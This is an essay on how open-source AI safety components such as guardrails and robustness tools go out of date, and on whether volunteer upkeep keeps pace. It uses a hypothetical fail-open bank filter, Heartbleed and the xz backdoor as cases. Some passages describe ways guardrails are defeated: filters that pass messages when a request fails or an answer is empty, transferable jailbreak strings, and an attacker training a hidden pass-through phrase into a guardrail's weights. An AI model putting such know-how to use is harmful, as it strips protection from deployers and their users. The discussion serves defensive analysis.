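# The obsolescence of AI systems and the upkeep of open-source safety components

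## What an AI safety component is and how it goes out of date

An AI safety component is a piece of software, or a small model, that tests, filters or secures an AI system. It is separate from the system itself, so a bank can run a customer chatbot on one company's language model and put another company's filter in front of it. Much of this code is open source, free for anyone to download and change, and in most cases nobody has a duty to keep it working. Meanwhile, providers release new models and retire old ones. When a provider retires a model, it stops serving it, and every request to that model fails. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025 and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, retired it on 30 November 2026. Anyone who built a filter on Sonnet 4.5 could run it on that model for at most fourteen months, and had two months' notice of the retirement.

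The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defines "safety component" differently, as a part of a product or AI system that serves to prevent risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. A model that controls a lift's brakes would count, but a filter that stops a chatbot from writing insults probably would not. A recital in the same regulation does mention filters, listing "runtime prompt guardrails" among the safeguards that can keep a system from producing sexual images of people without their consent. Such safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so a provider could fall short just by leaving an old one in place.

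### The kinds of component

The most familiar AI safety component is the guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or flags what it classes as harmful. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the model's weights and is expensive to redo. A guardrail can be a much smaller model that a company updates on its own schedule. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1.7 billion parameters that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs in production. Some guardrails have no model of their own. NVIDIA's open-source toolkit *NeMo Guardrails* includes a check that prompts a general language model to judge whether the user's message would lead a model to break moderation policies. An answer of "yes" blocks the message, and "no" lets it through (NVIDIA, *LLM Self-Check*).

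Robustness test tools measure how well a model performs when its inputs are noisy or someone has tampered with them. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 28 such tools. One of them, CleverHans, can make tiny changes to a picture so that an image classifier mislabels it, and the developer then counts how often this works. Fairness test tools check for systematic differences in how a model treats groups of people. A lender can use Fairlearn, one of the better-known tools surveyed in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), to compare a credit model's error rates for men and women and then apply an algorithm that narrows the gap.

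Evaluation software is more general. It runs a set of prompts through a model and scores the answers, so a team can compare this month's model with last month's. These tools get retired too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation service and directed users to Promptfoo, which is open source.

Security fixes are the least visible kind of safety component. Models run on ordinary software, such as the PyTorch library, which does a neural network's arithmetic, and that software has vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the code that loads model files has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the machine with a doctored file. The fix may be ten lines long and have nothing to do with AI, but until someone installs it, an attacker can use the flaw to switch off every guardrail on that machine.

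### Who can repair what

Open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code under its licence. Open weights means that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and use them to run it, whether or not the training code and data are public. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, distinguishes sharply between the two because outsiders cannot repeat the training or trace the source of a fault without the code and data. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* records that when volunteers tested its definition of open-source AI, OLMo from the research institute AI2 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

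The difference matters for the upkeep of filters, but less than the Initiative suggests. The Initiative describes the changes outsiders can make with only the weights as superficial fine-tuning. Yet Sangfor's guardrail is a retrained version of Qwen3, an open-weights model from Alibaba, and the company has updated it the same way against six new threats. However, Sangfor cannot go through Qwen3's original training data to find out why the guardrail misses something.

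A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes to a project and publish new versions, though usage varies, and some maintainers write no code, according to Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project*. Anyone can propose a repair to an open-source guardrail, but only a maintainer can add it to the official version. Small projects often have one or two maintainers. Some projects also have a steward, an organisation that takes lasting responsibility for a project it does not sell. According to the European Commission, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives stewards light duties and exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

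A dependency is software that other software needs to run. A guardrail written in Python may need PyTorch, which needs further packages, so a bank that installs the guardrail depends on all of them. The bank is a downstream user, someone who builds on a component that others made.

Maintainers who want to stop working on a project can archive it. GitHub hosts most such projects, and according to its help page *Archiving repositories*, archiving makes the code and discussion read-only, though the owner can reverse this. While a project is archived, nobody can report new flaws there, but other people can still fork it, which means copying it and developing the copy independently. LLM Guard, a filter that scans prompts and answers for attacks and leaked personal data, has been both archived and forked. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* lists it as archived, with a last release in May 2025, and *LLM Guard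 Rails* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offers a fork by another developer.

Most projects that stop are never archived. Researchers call them inactive, but each study defines inactivity differently. Owotogbe and colleagues count a project as inactive after 180 days without a change to its main code. Mim and colleagues use a statistical classifier, which typically labels a project inactive if it has had little activity over two years. An inactive project may still work, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, so counts of inactive projects don't measure how many are broken.

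### Four ways of going out of date

A component can go out of date because the software it depends on changes, the model it relies on is replaced, attackers or users change their behaviour, or its maintainers leave. These are separate processes with different remedies.

Suppose a developer wrote the filter in early 2025 for a bank's chatbot and published it as open source. It works much like NVIDIA's self-check. It sends each customer message to a hosted language model with a yes-or-no question about whether the message tries to make the chatbot break its rules. The filter blocks the message if the reply begins with "yes" and lets it through otherwise. It also lets the message through if the request to the model fails, because the developer did not want a network fault to take the chatbot offline.

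The most routine changes are those in the underlying software. Robustness tools call functions in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and when a new version renames or drops a function, somebody has to adapt the tool. Often the program crashes, but the imaginary filter fails quietly. Its requests set the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into an answer, to zero so that the same message always gets the same verdict. Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its interface, and a request that includes it now returns an error. When a routine update moves the filter to the new version, every request fails, so every message passes and customers see nothing wrong with the chatbot.

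The developer notices after a few weeks and deletes the setting. Then the provider retires the model. Retirements affect published examples as well as products. NVIDIA's *Input Rails*, an older tutorial, shows how to build a filter on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed for shutdown on 28 September 2026. The developer of the imaginary filter switches to the recommended successor, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The filter still allows only a short reply. On some messages the model reaches that limit while still reasoning and returns an empty answer, which does not begin with "yes".

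NVIDIA documents this problem. By default, its input and output checks treat an empty answer as unsafe and block the message. Its fact-checking filter needed an explicit rule to reject empty answers, because its scoring would otherwise have accepted them. The imaginary filter has no such rule. It still returns a verdict on easy messages, so a quick trial looks fine. It probably returns blanks on the messages that take the most thought, which are the ones the bank most needed the filter for.

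Now suppose the developer repairs that too, and the software and the model both stay unchanged for a year. The filter can still go out of date, because the people who write to the chatbot change. This is a case of distribution shift, in which the inputs no longer resemble the ones a model saw in training or the ones an author had in mind when writing the filter's instructions. Ming and colleagues separate two versions of it. In one, attackers put a familiar harmful request into an unfamiliar form. In the other, the form is ordinary but the harm is new, as when a bank told Sangfor that its guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. Such a message doesn't look like an attack, so the imaginary filter promptly gets a well-formed "no" from its model and passes the message on without raising an alarm.

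If the bank had sent one known bad message through the filter every morning, it would have discovered the rejected setting on the first day, and a hard enough test message would have exposed the empty answers. This routine does little to detect new behaviour, because people can only write test messages for behaviour they already know about. Robustness tools have the same weakness, which can mislead even careful users. A model that withstands every attack in an old tool gets a good result, but Owotogbe and colleagues warn that such outdated tests can give "a false sense of security".

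Finally, the developer changes jobs. At first, the filter blocks exactly what it did before. But the next time the interface changes or a customer reports a new kind of request, nobody with the right to publish a new version is reading the reports. The project page shows little sign of this. CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, when Owotogbe and colleagues classed it as inactive in January 2026, along with 21 of the other tools they studied. Stars accumulate over the years and are seldom removed, so they are a poor guide to whether anyone still maintains a project.

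### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Every repair has to go through the same five steps: finding the problem, checking that it is real, writing a fix, releasing it, and getting everyone who runs the component to install it. This list is simplified from *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

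Finding includes reporting, because the maintainer can't act on a finding that a researcher keeps private. Checking means reproducing the problem and deciding how urgent it is relative to other reports. Fixing includes testing the repair as well as writing it, since a hasty change to a filter may block many legitimate messages. Releasing means publishing the new version with a notice of what was wrong. Attackers can use that notice to find the flaw, so anyone slow to install the new version can be at greater risk after the release than before it. CERT/CC's division of labour assigns installing to the deployer alone, meaning whoever runs the software. The maintainer of an open-source guardrail usually has no list of deployers and no way to update their machines.

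Fixing a filter that is itself a model usually means training it on new data. Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor used to do this by hand, controlling every step and paying the people who did the work. An in-house security team discovered an attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and redeployed the guardrail. Each threat took between a few days and a couple of weeks, and the team could handle three or four a month.

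In open source, different people are responsible for different links in the chain, and many of them have never met. A fix may also have to go through the chain more than once. If a guardrail requires an older version of PyTorch, the bank cannot install a PyTorch security fix until the guardrail's maintainers allow the newer version. Forks can break the chain too. A company that still installs the original LLM Guard package does not get repairs made to the fork, because the fork has a different name and somebody at the company has to know to switch.

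A delay at any step holds up the whole repair, so finding flaws faster helps little when one volunteer does all the checking. People disagree about whether open communities can complete repairs as fast as models and attacks change, and whether doing so requires organisations with paid staff. They also disagree about AI tools, which can find flaws and write fixes but give maintainers more to check.

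## The case that open development keeps safety code current

The best-known argument that open communities can keep up is in Raymond's (1997) *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*. The essay describes how several thousand part-time developers, connected only by the internet, built Linux without a central plan. Raymond had expected such a project to fail. To find out why it didn't, he ran his own small email program, fetchmail, the same way, releasing early and welcoming contributors. It succeeded, and he concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

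In the fuller wording in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond says that a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He was arguing against the view that bugs are deep problems that only a dedicated few can clear out, after months of work. The bank's filter from the previous section shows the appeal of his claim. Its lone developer took weeks to notice that a new interface was rejecting every request. If five hundred companies had been running the same filter, one of them would probably have noticed on the first day, and somebody at another would have known which setting to delete.

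The argument depends on there being reviewers who can recognise a fault and who actually look. Raymond states the first condition ("large enough") but gives no number. Ability is a constraint for guardrails, because a useful reviewer has to know something about both machine learning and how people attack it. A program with many users can also have few people reading its code, because each user may assume that others have checked it. The argument also depends on contributors acting in good faith, which the person who planted a backdoor in the xz compression tool did not do.

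Security flaws are also harder to find than ordinary bugs. Testers notice ordinary bugs because the program misbehaves in front of them, but a program with a security flaw can work perfectly for everyone except an attacker. Guardrails have both kinds of fault. A customer will complain if a filter wrongly blocks them, but when it wrongly lets an attack through, usually only the attacker sees it. An open community will therefore probably be better at correcting a filter that blocks too much than at updating it to stop new attacks.

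### Forks, downloads and shared costs

Supporters of open development also argue that users can maintain the code without its owner, a point that depends less on the number of reviewers. OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, began as a fork of another system, NetBSD. If the vendor of a closed filter shuts down, its customers have no code to copy. A single capable user can start a fork, though the right to fork doesn't guarantee that anyone will be willing to do the work.

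A provider also cannot retire a downloaded model that runs on the bank's own machine. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, count this control over the tools as protection against unexpected model updates. Suppose the developer of the bank's filter had built it on Llama Guard 3, Meta's family of open-weights guardrail models, the smallest of which has about a billion parameters. Neither the retirement nor the successor model's blank answers would have affected the filter. The downloaded copy would have kept giving the same verdicts, including the wrong ones on requests for help with gambling. Keeping a copy gives the bank valuable control over when to replace the model, but it does not bring the filter up to date.

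Open development can also reduce costs. Ten banks that each kept a security team like Sangfor's would duplicate much of the same work, but if they shared a guardrail, each could handle a different threat and publish the result. This is probably the best economic argument for open safety code. The drawback is that a bank that contributes nothing gets the same repairs.

Red Hat makes a similar argument about warnings. Its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, complains that companies investigate AI security incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. With NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and others, Red Hat has drafted a proposal for an exchange that would collect findings about AI failures in confidence and pass them on without assigning blame. Wright also points out that much of what secures an AI agent is ordinary software, such as the sandbox that limits what the agent can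 access. Linux showed that open development can make software reliable enough for large companies, which, he notes, sceptics once said only closed development could do. Red Hat sells open-source software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Linux is also an unusually favourable example, since few projects have attracted so many developers.

### Swapping a guardrail instead of repairing it

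An outdated component matters less if its users can easily replace it. This is not yet easy, because guardrails take different inputs and return different kinds of output. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier, accepts at most 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time and returns a label. Llama Guard 3 accepts up to 128,000 tokens and returns its verdict as text. A chatbot whose code is written to handle a label can't parse that text, so changing the guardrail means rewriting the code around it.

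Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the maker of the Firefox browser, built a tool called any-guardrail to remove this obstacle. *Introducing any-guardrail* explains that the tool contains code for each guardrail that prepares the message in the form the guardrail needs, runs the model and converts the answer into a standard result. The developer's program only needs to create a guardrail by name, pass it a message to validate, and read the "valid" field in the result. To try another guardrail, the developer changes the name and supplies any settings the new one requires, without changing the rest of the program.

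For the bank, this could replace weeks of repair with an afternoon of testing. The bank would still need to test because guardrails check for different things. One that detects attempts to hijack a chatbot and one that detects hate speech can both return "valid" for the same message, so carelessly swapping one name for the other could remove a protection without causing an error. Mozilla.ai itself notes that guardrails often perform poorly in a particular company's setting because their categories of harm don't match the company's needs, or because real messages differ from the training data.

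The tool also needs upkeep, because somebody has to write the connecting code for every new guardrail, which Mozilla.ai calls an "evergreen problem". The common interface moves that work from every user to one project. This saves work as long as the project lasts and other people keep publishing guardrails worth switching to.

### What the Columbia Convening concluded

The fullest statement of the open-development view for AI safety tools came out of the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which Mozilla and Columbia University funded and hosted in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Working groups spent six weeks preparing for the meeting, and more than 45 people took part, from companies such as Meta, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face and from universities and civil society. François and colleagues, who wrote up the proceedings, conclude that openness can make AI safer because outsiders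 can examine the tools, people can fix problems locally without waiting for a central authority, and communities in different cultures can have a say in what counts as harm.

The organisers were not neutral, having coordinated an open letter a year earlier, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The proceedings contain arguments and a catalogue of tools, but no measurements of how quickly repairs were made. The gaps acknowledged in them are therefore more informative than the agreement they report.

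François and colleagues acknowledge that the pace of AI development makes it "difficult to keep safety interventions and tooling up to date". Developers have built many tools that duplicate one another and don't work together, which reduces the savings that sharing is supposed to bring. Most filters are trained on a fixed set of policies, and when the inputs change over time, a company may have to retrain the filter as well as the main model. Most of the available defences against jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model out of its rules, are research artefacts rather than finished products. The working groups found few tools for monitoring a model's safety once it is in use, and no open benchmark specifically for child safety.

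Their catalogue of 20 content filters also shows that the right to repair is uneven. Thirteen work only in English, and only four, including AI2's WildGuard, come with their training data. Outsiders can retrain most of the others but can't trace their faults, which is also Sangfor's position with Qwen3.

The participants responded by asking for better open tools, particularly filters that developers can adjust to their own policies. They point to a method from Google that adapts a language model into a custom filter with a few hundred examples. Columbia and Mozilla have also helped to launch ROOST, an organisation that develops and maintains open-source safety software. ROOST goes further than Raymond's account, because it takes on the maintenance itself instead of waiting for volunteers.

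### What happened to heavily reviewed code

Open projects keep their old versions, so researchers can work out when a flaw entered the code and how long it stayed there. *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, an early study by Rescorla of whether review makes software safer, had discouraging results. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at the same rate for years, however many its developers fix. Three of the four operating systems he examined, including the open-source FreeBSD, showed no convincing decline in that rate.

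In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) answered with a study of OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers worked so hard on security that if it showed no improvement, other systems presumably wouldn't either. They followed the code through fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with the May 1998 release. They combined the project's security notices with four public databases, then went through the old source code by hand to determine when each flaw was introduced and fixed.

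The researchers found 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had been in the code since the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. According to the one statistical model that fitted the data, people had found 67.6 per cent of the old flaws by the end of the period, which would leave about 40 undiscovered. The code therefore got safer with age, but slowly. Half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to find.

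This is good evidence that sustained review works, but weaker evidence for Raymond's explanation of why. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how many people were looking for vulnerabilities, so some of the decline could reflect a loss of interest. They also had no closed system for comparison. OpenBSD's developers had carried out an extensive security audit before the study began, and a committed team reading its own code line by line looks rather like the "dedicated few" whom Raymond thought a crowd could outdo.

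In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They counted 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. In both, the number of flaws per line of code fell over time, although part of the fall in the latest versions may come from flaws nobody had found yet. Newly written code was not reliably safer than new code had been in the past.

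The comparison between OpenBSD and Firefox gives Raymond some support. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 in Firefox, and Shi and colleagues suggest that Firefox's much larger developer community is one reason for the difference, along with its test releases and bug tracker. (These figures are lower than Ozment and Schechter's partly because Shi and colleagues assume that each flaw arrived on the latest plausible date.) But Firefox also had nearly ten times as many flaws per line, so its larger community had many more flaws to find.

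For most of these flaws, the developers published a fix on the day they disclosed the flaw. Projects commonly keep a flaw private until the fix is ready, so the disclosure date doesn't show how long the fix took. *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) gives a median of about 87 days to resolve a vulnerability in Hadoop and httpd, two of the Apache projects with the most developers. The slowest fix in httpd, a widely used web server, took 1,842 days.

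The largest study gives less reason to expect that a crowd of contributors will find flaws quickly. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from eleven large open-source projects. They estimated each flaw's age from the history of the lines its fix changed, and checked the method against 1,171 cases whose true origin was known. On average, a flaw survived 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was roughly two years in Chromium, the code base behind Google's browser, and seven in OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw.

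These lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. The probability that a flaw lasts longer than *t* days is about e^(−*t*/1501), so about 22 per cent of the surviving flaws disappear each year, and half are gone after 1,041 days. A flaw that has escaped notice for five years is about as likely to last another year as a new one. If reviewers made most bugs shallow, one would expect discoveries to be concentrated soon after flaws were introduced.

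The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it less likely that this is because developers now create fewer new flaws and are working through the old ones, since that should have changed the shape of the curve, and it didn't. They do find one sign of health, which is that developers replace vulnerable code sooner than the code around it, and in Chromium the gap has widened. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), which looks at collections of software packages instead of single large projects, also finds flaws lasting longer, despite what may be more active communities.

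All these figures leave out the flaws that nobody found. Flaws in FFmpeg, a video library, had the second-shortest average lifetime of the eleven projects, at about three years. Yet *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a sixteen-year-old flaw there. Human reviewers had missed it, and so had automated tests that feed the program millions of random videos. An attacker can trigger it only by splitting a single frame into 65,536 slices. Real videos use a handful, so an ordinary user would never come across it. The same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, in networking code that dates from 1998. That flaw was present for almost the whole period that both OpenBSD studies cover, but neither could count it because nobody had found it yet.

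### From operating systems to guardrails

Most safety components are small, unlike OpenBSD, and most of the robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues catalogued are inactive. Ordinary Python packages are a closer comparison, since many guardrails are distributed as Python packages. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 vulnerability reports in 686 Python packages. Maintainers fixed about 41 per cent of the flaws only after they had become public, with a median delay of two months. In Firefox, a fix was almost always ready by the time a flaw became public.

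Small tools have the advantage of being easier to review. A filter of a few hundred lines has far fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed than an operating system of ten million, and a competent person can read all of it in a day. Their disadvantage is that somebody has to decide to spend a day reading them.

OpenBSD's improvement with age may also not carry over to safety components, because it happened largely through repairs to code that otherwise stayed the same. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 61 per cent of its lines were unchanged from the first version, so each repair reduced a roughly fixed stock of old flaws. A safety component has to follow every new model and interface, so its maintainers keep adding new code, which Shi and colleagues found no safer than before. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* traces most of the changes that introduce flaws to developers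 with heavy workloads, often while they are doing maintenance. Frequent updates keep a tool working, but they also reduce the benefit of earlier review.

The comparison is even weaker for a guardrail that is itself a model. People keep inventing new attacks, so there is no fixed set to work through. Raymond's co-developers also cannot find a fault by reading the filter, because its behaviour depends on a billion or more numbers that a person cannot interpret by looking at them. The only practical way to find a weakness is to send the filter messages and see what gets through, which Raymond's testers can still do.

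A crowd of testers already exists, though many of them are not trying to help. People share jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and public websites, and François and colleagues list an open dataset of 1,405 jailbreaks collected from such places. A maintainer can use collections like this to test or retrain a guardrail without paying anyone to invent attacks. This makes problems much cheaper to find, but the maintainer still has to do the rest of the repair.

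## The case that volunteer upkeep falls behind

Sceptics can accept that strangers will find problems for free, but they doubt that volunteers will do the rest of the upkeep, which is slow, often dull, and falls to the same few people month after month. The strongest version of their argument is that too little of this work gets done even when every user wants it done and would benefit from it.

### Why nobody pays for the repair

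Suppose a repair to a shared guardrail would cost €10,000 of an engineer's time and save each of ten banks €3,000. The repair is worth making, because the banks would save €30,000 in total. But a bank that paid for it alone would lose €7,000, while one that waited for another to pay would gain €3,000, so each bank has a reason to wait. *Roads and Bridges*, a Ford Foundation report on open-source infrastructure maintainers, describes the same reluctance among real companies, which may not want to sponsor work that also helps a competitor who paid nothing. The banks could split the bill, but somebody would have to organise that, and open-source software has no equivalent of a highways authority to do it.

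This reasoning doesn't hold if one of the banks stands to lose €15,000, because that bank would pay for the repair itself and the other nine would benefit. It would also have a reason to give the fix to the project, since otherwise it would have to reapply it to every new release. Some open-source maintenance does work this way. Hewlett Packard Enterprise employed a developer to look after Python libraries it depended on, including one whose author could only work on it in his free time. Free-riding therefore blocks a repair only when no single user has enough at stake. That is probably common with guardrails. A filter that misses a few more attacks each month harms each user only slightly, and none of them can easily tell how much, so it would take longer to find a sponsor than a filter that crashed.

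The law doesn't make volunteers keep their code working. Under the MIT licence, one of the most widely used, code comes "as is" and without any warranty, and the other common licences have similar terms. A bank whose free filter stops working has no claim against the person who wrote it. Making volunteers liable for faults would be risky, since few would then publish their code.

Many safety tools begin as research, and academic careers reward publishing new tools more than maintaining old ones. A doctoral student who publishes a new jailbreak filter gets a paper and perhaps some citations, but gets neither for adapting the filter to the following year's models. Nesbitt, in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, uses the term "thesis orphan" for code that is left behind when the student graduates and that nobody in the laboratory that nominally owns it knows well enough to continue.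 Other researchers may still be citing the paper years after the code has stopped working. Outside universities, developers who contribute to build a reputation also prefer new and popular projects, according to the Ford Foundation, and some leave once they have found a job.

Plenty of volunteers carry on anyway, out of pride or a sense of obligation. Arash Payan spent an hour or two a month maintaining a small library for iPhone apps after he had moved on from iPhone programming, because so many people used it. At the other extreme, Linux is so important that companies pay for its upkeep. According to the Ford Foundation, the trouble lies with the projects in between, which need a lot of maintenance but are not prominent enough to attract corporate support. Guardrails are probably among them, since the upkeep that occupied Sangfor's paid team is far more than a volunteer can do in a couple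 of evenings. Small teams are also normal for popular software. Researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais found in 2015 that 64 per cent of 133 heavily used GitHub projects depended on one or two developers.

Nesbitt lists 28 ways projects die. Sometimes the maintainer leaves, a company lays off the team, or a grant ends and a project that had grown to need full-time staff is left with people who can work on it only in the evenings. Sometimes the maintainer stays but is exhausted, and accepts typo fixes while changes that need real thought wait for years. In other cases, bots keep updating a project that no human reads. Projects of these last two kinds look healthy in any count of recent activity. A project can also die because one of its dependencies does, or because a company withdraws the service it was built around, as happened to the bank's filter when the provider retired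 its model.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is the standard example of widely used software that few people paid for. It encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, and about half a million sites relied on it in 2014 (Schneier, 2014, *The Human Side of Heartbleed*). That April, its developers announced a flaw that became known as Heartbleed.

The flaw was in a feature called the heartbeat, which lets two computers check that the connection between them is still alive. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains that OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single word, claim it was 64 kilobytes long, and get back the word followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's secret encryption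 keys. The attacker could repeat this as often as necessary. It left no trace in the server's logs, according to *The Heartbleed Bug*, a page by one of the two teams that found the flaw. The repair was a check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its real one.

An unpaid volunteer, a German graduate student, made the mistake in 2011, and a British consultant approved the change. The student knew the heartbeat feature well, having co-written its specification. The code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users the following March. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. The flaw had been in the code for almost 27 months, a short time for a flaw in OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that by then it exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of popular websites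 with encrypted connections.

Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, described its finances in an open letter that Zeus News reproduces. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. The developers earned most of the rest by consulting at $250 an hour, but nearly all their clients wanted particular features, and hardly any paid for code review or security work. Nobody had time to work on about $100,000 of signed contracts. MIT Technology Review counted eleven developers, one of them full-time. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) counts no full-time developers, presumably because that one lived on consulting, and almost 1,500 unaddressed reports. Marquess blamed large companies that sold products containing OpenSSL and had "never lifted a finger" to help.

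Heartbleed also weakens Raymond's argument that enough eyeballs will find any bug. The code was public, and banks, governments and large technology companies depended on it. Academic security researchers had been studying OpenSSL for years and would have been proud to find the flaw, but they missed it. Marquess thought the mystery was "why it hasn't happened more often".

Defenders of open source responded within days. CircleID (2014) conceded that openness doesn't prevent bugs but argued that it makes them very fast to fix, since most of the vulnerable systems had been patched after little more than a week. That is fair, but Durumeric and colleagues saw the first attempted attacks less than a day after the announcement, and found that 3 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after it.

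OpenSSL's improvement after Heartbleed is a better answer. Google and the OpenBSD developers each started a fork. The Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two developers and the team's first meeting in fifteen years, and donations paid for two more developers. By the end of 2014, according to Walden, the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members. Code changes rose from about 46 a month to nearly 170, the developers cut about a tenth of the code, and most of the improvements in its quality lasted until at least 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 the project found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, 86 of them in code that predated Heartbleed.

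So an almost dead project can recover fairly quickly. But those 86 flaws were present while OpenSSL's record looked respectable, with about four reported vulnerabilities a year. Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking very hard. The same could be true of a guardrail with no reported bypasses. The money also arrived only after a flaw made news worldwide. A guardrail is less likely to get such publicity, because its misses usually go unnoticed.

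### The xz backdoor

A shortage of maintainers can also give an attacker a way in. Lasse Collin designed the xz compression format in the 2000s with help from others, and maintained the software without pay as Linux systems came to depend on it. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and then several more. In April 2022, someone posting as Jigar Kumar began to complain that Collin was taking too long to accept Tan's work. In May, someone posting as Dennis Ens asked whether part of the project still had a maintainer.

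Over the next few weeks the messages became harsher. Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until xz had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and added that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Many of the complainers' email addresses have not been found anywhere else on the internet, so whoever controlled Tan's account probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

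It worked. At the end of June 2022 Collin told the list that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. By the end of December Tan could add code directly, which meant no one else had to approve it (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023 Tan published a release and arranged to receive the bug reports about xz from Google's automated testing service.

Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, more than two years after that first harmless patch. Most of it was in compression test files, which nobody expects to be readable. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would have missed it. On Debian, Fedora and some other Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads xz's code. There, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

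Andres Freund, a developer who was not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processing power. He reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 without it. He traced the delay to the backdoor and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first infected release. Few Linux distributions had adopted that release by then, and most of those had it only in test versions. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that he had apparently found the backdoor before anyone could use it.

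Supporters of open source can fairly claim this as a success. Freund could trace the delay into the code, compare the release with the repository and show everyone what he had found. A customer of a closed product could have done little more than report slow logins to the vendor. But Freund only started looking because logins were slow, and they were slow because part of the backdoor happened to be inefficient. Nobody had caught it by reviewing the code in five weeks. If Tan had written that part more efficiently, the infected version might well have reached ordinary servers.

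The attack also complicates the obvious remedy for an overworked maintainer, which is to find a second one, as Collin did. Nesbitt observes that xz looked healthier during the takeover because the attacker, as the new maintainer, was doing the work. Someone who took over a guardrail this way could add a phrase that makes it pass any message. A careful reader could find the phrase in ordinary code, but if the filter is a model, the attacker could train the phrase into its weights, where no reader would see it and it would cause no delay for someone like Freund to notice.

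### Copies that nobody can recall

Even when maintainers repair a fault promptly and honestly, the repair helps only the people who install it. A provider that hosts a model can update it for every user by changing it on its own servers. Users of open weights keep their own copies, which protects them from unwanted updates but also means the developer cannot withdraw a faulty copy or force anyone to replace it.

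Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), as part of their case against releasing the weights of the most capable models, at least at first. They were writing about general-purpose models, not filters, when Llama 2 was new. They accepted that openness usually helps the defenders of ordinary software more than the attackers, because attackers can often find flaws anyway, and a patch is fairly easy to write, normally removes the flaw completely, and reaches users through automatic updates.

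Seger and colleagues expected AI models to be different from ordinary open-source software. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers much more information than they could otherwise get. Researchers had recently used the weights of open models to generate strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, and the same strings also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, whose weights were secret. Developers often can't find the cause of a fault inside a model, so their repairs tend to be partial. Even with ordinary open-source software, they note, downstream users usually fail to install updates, either because they don't know about them or because the new version doesn't work with their other software.

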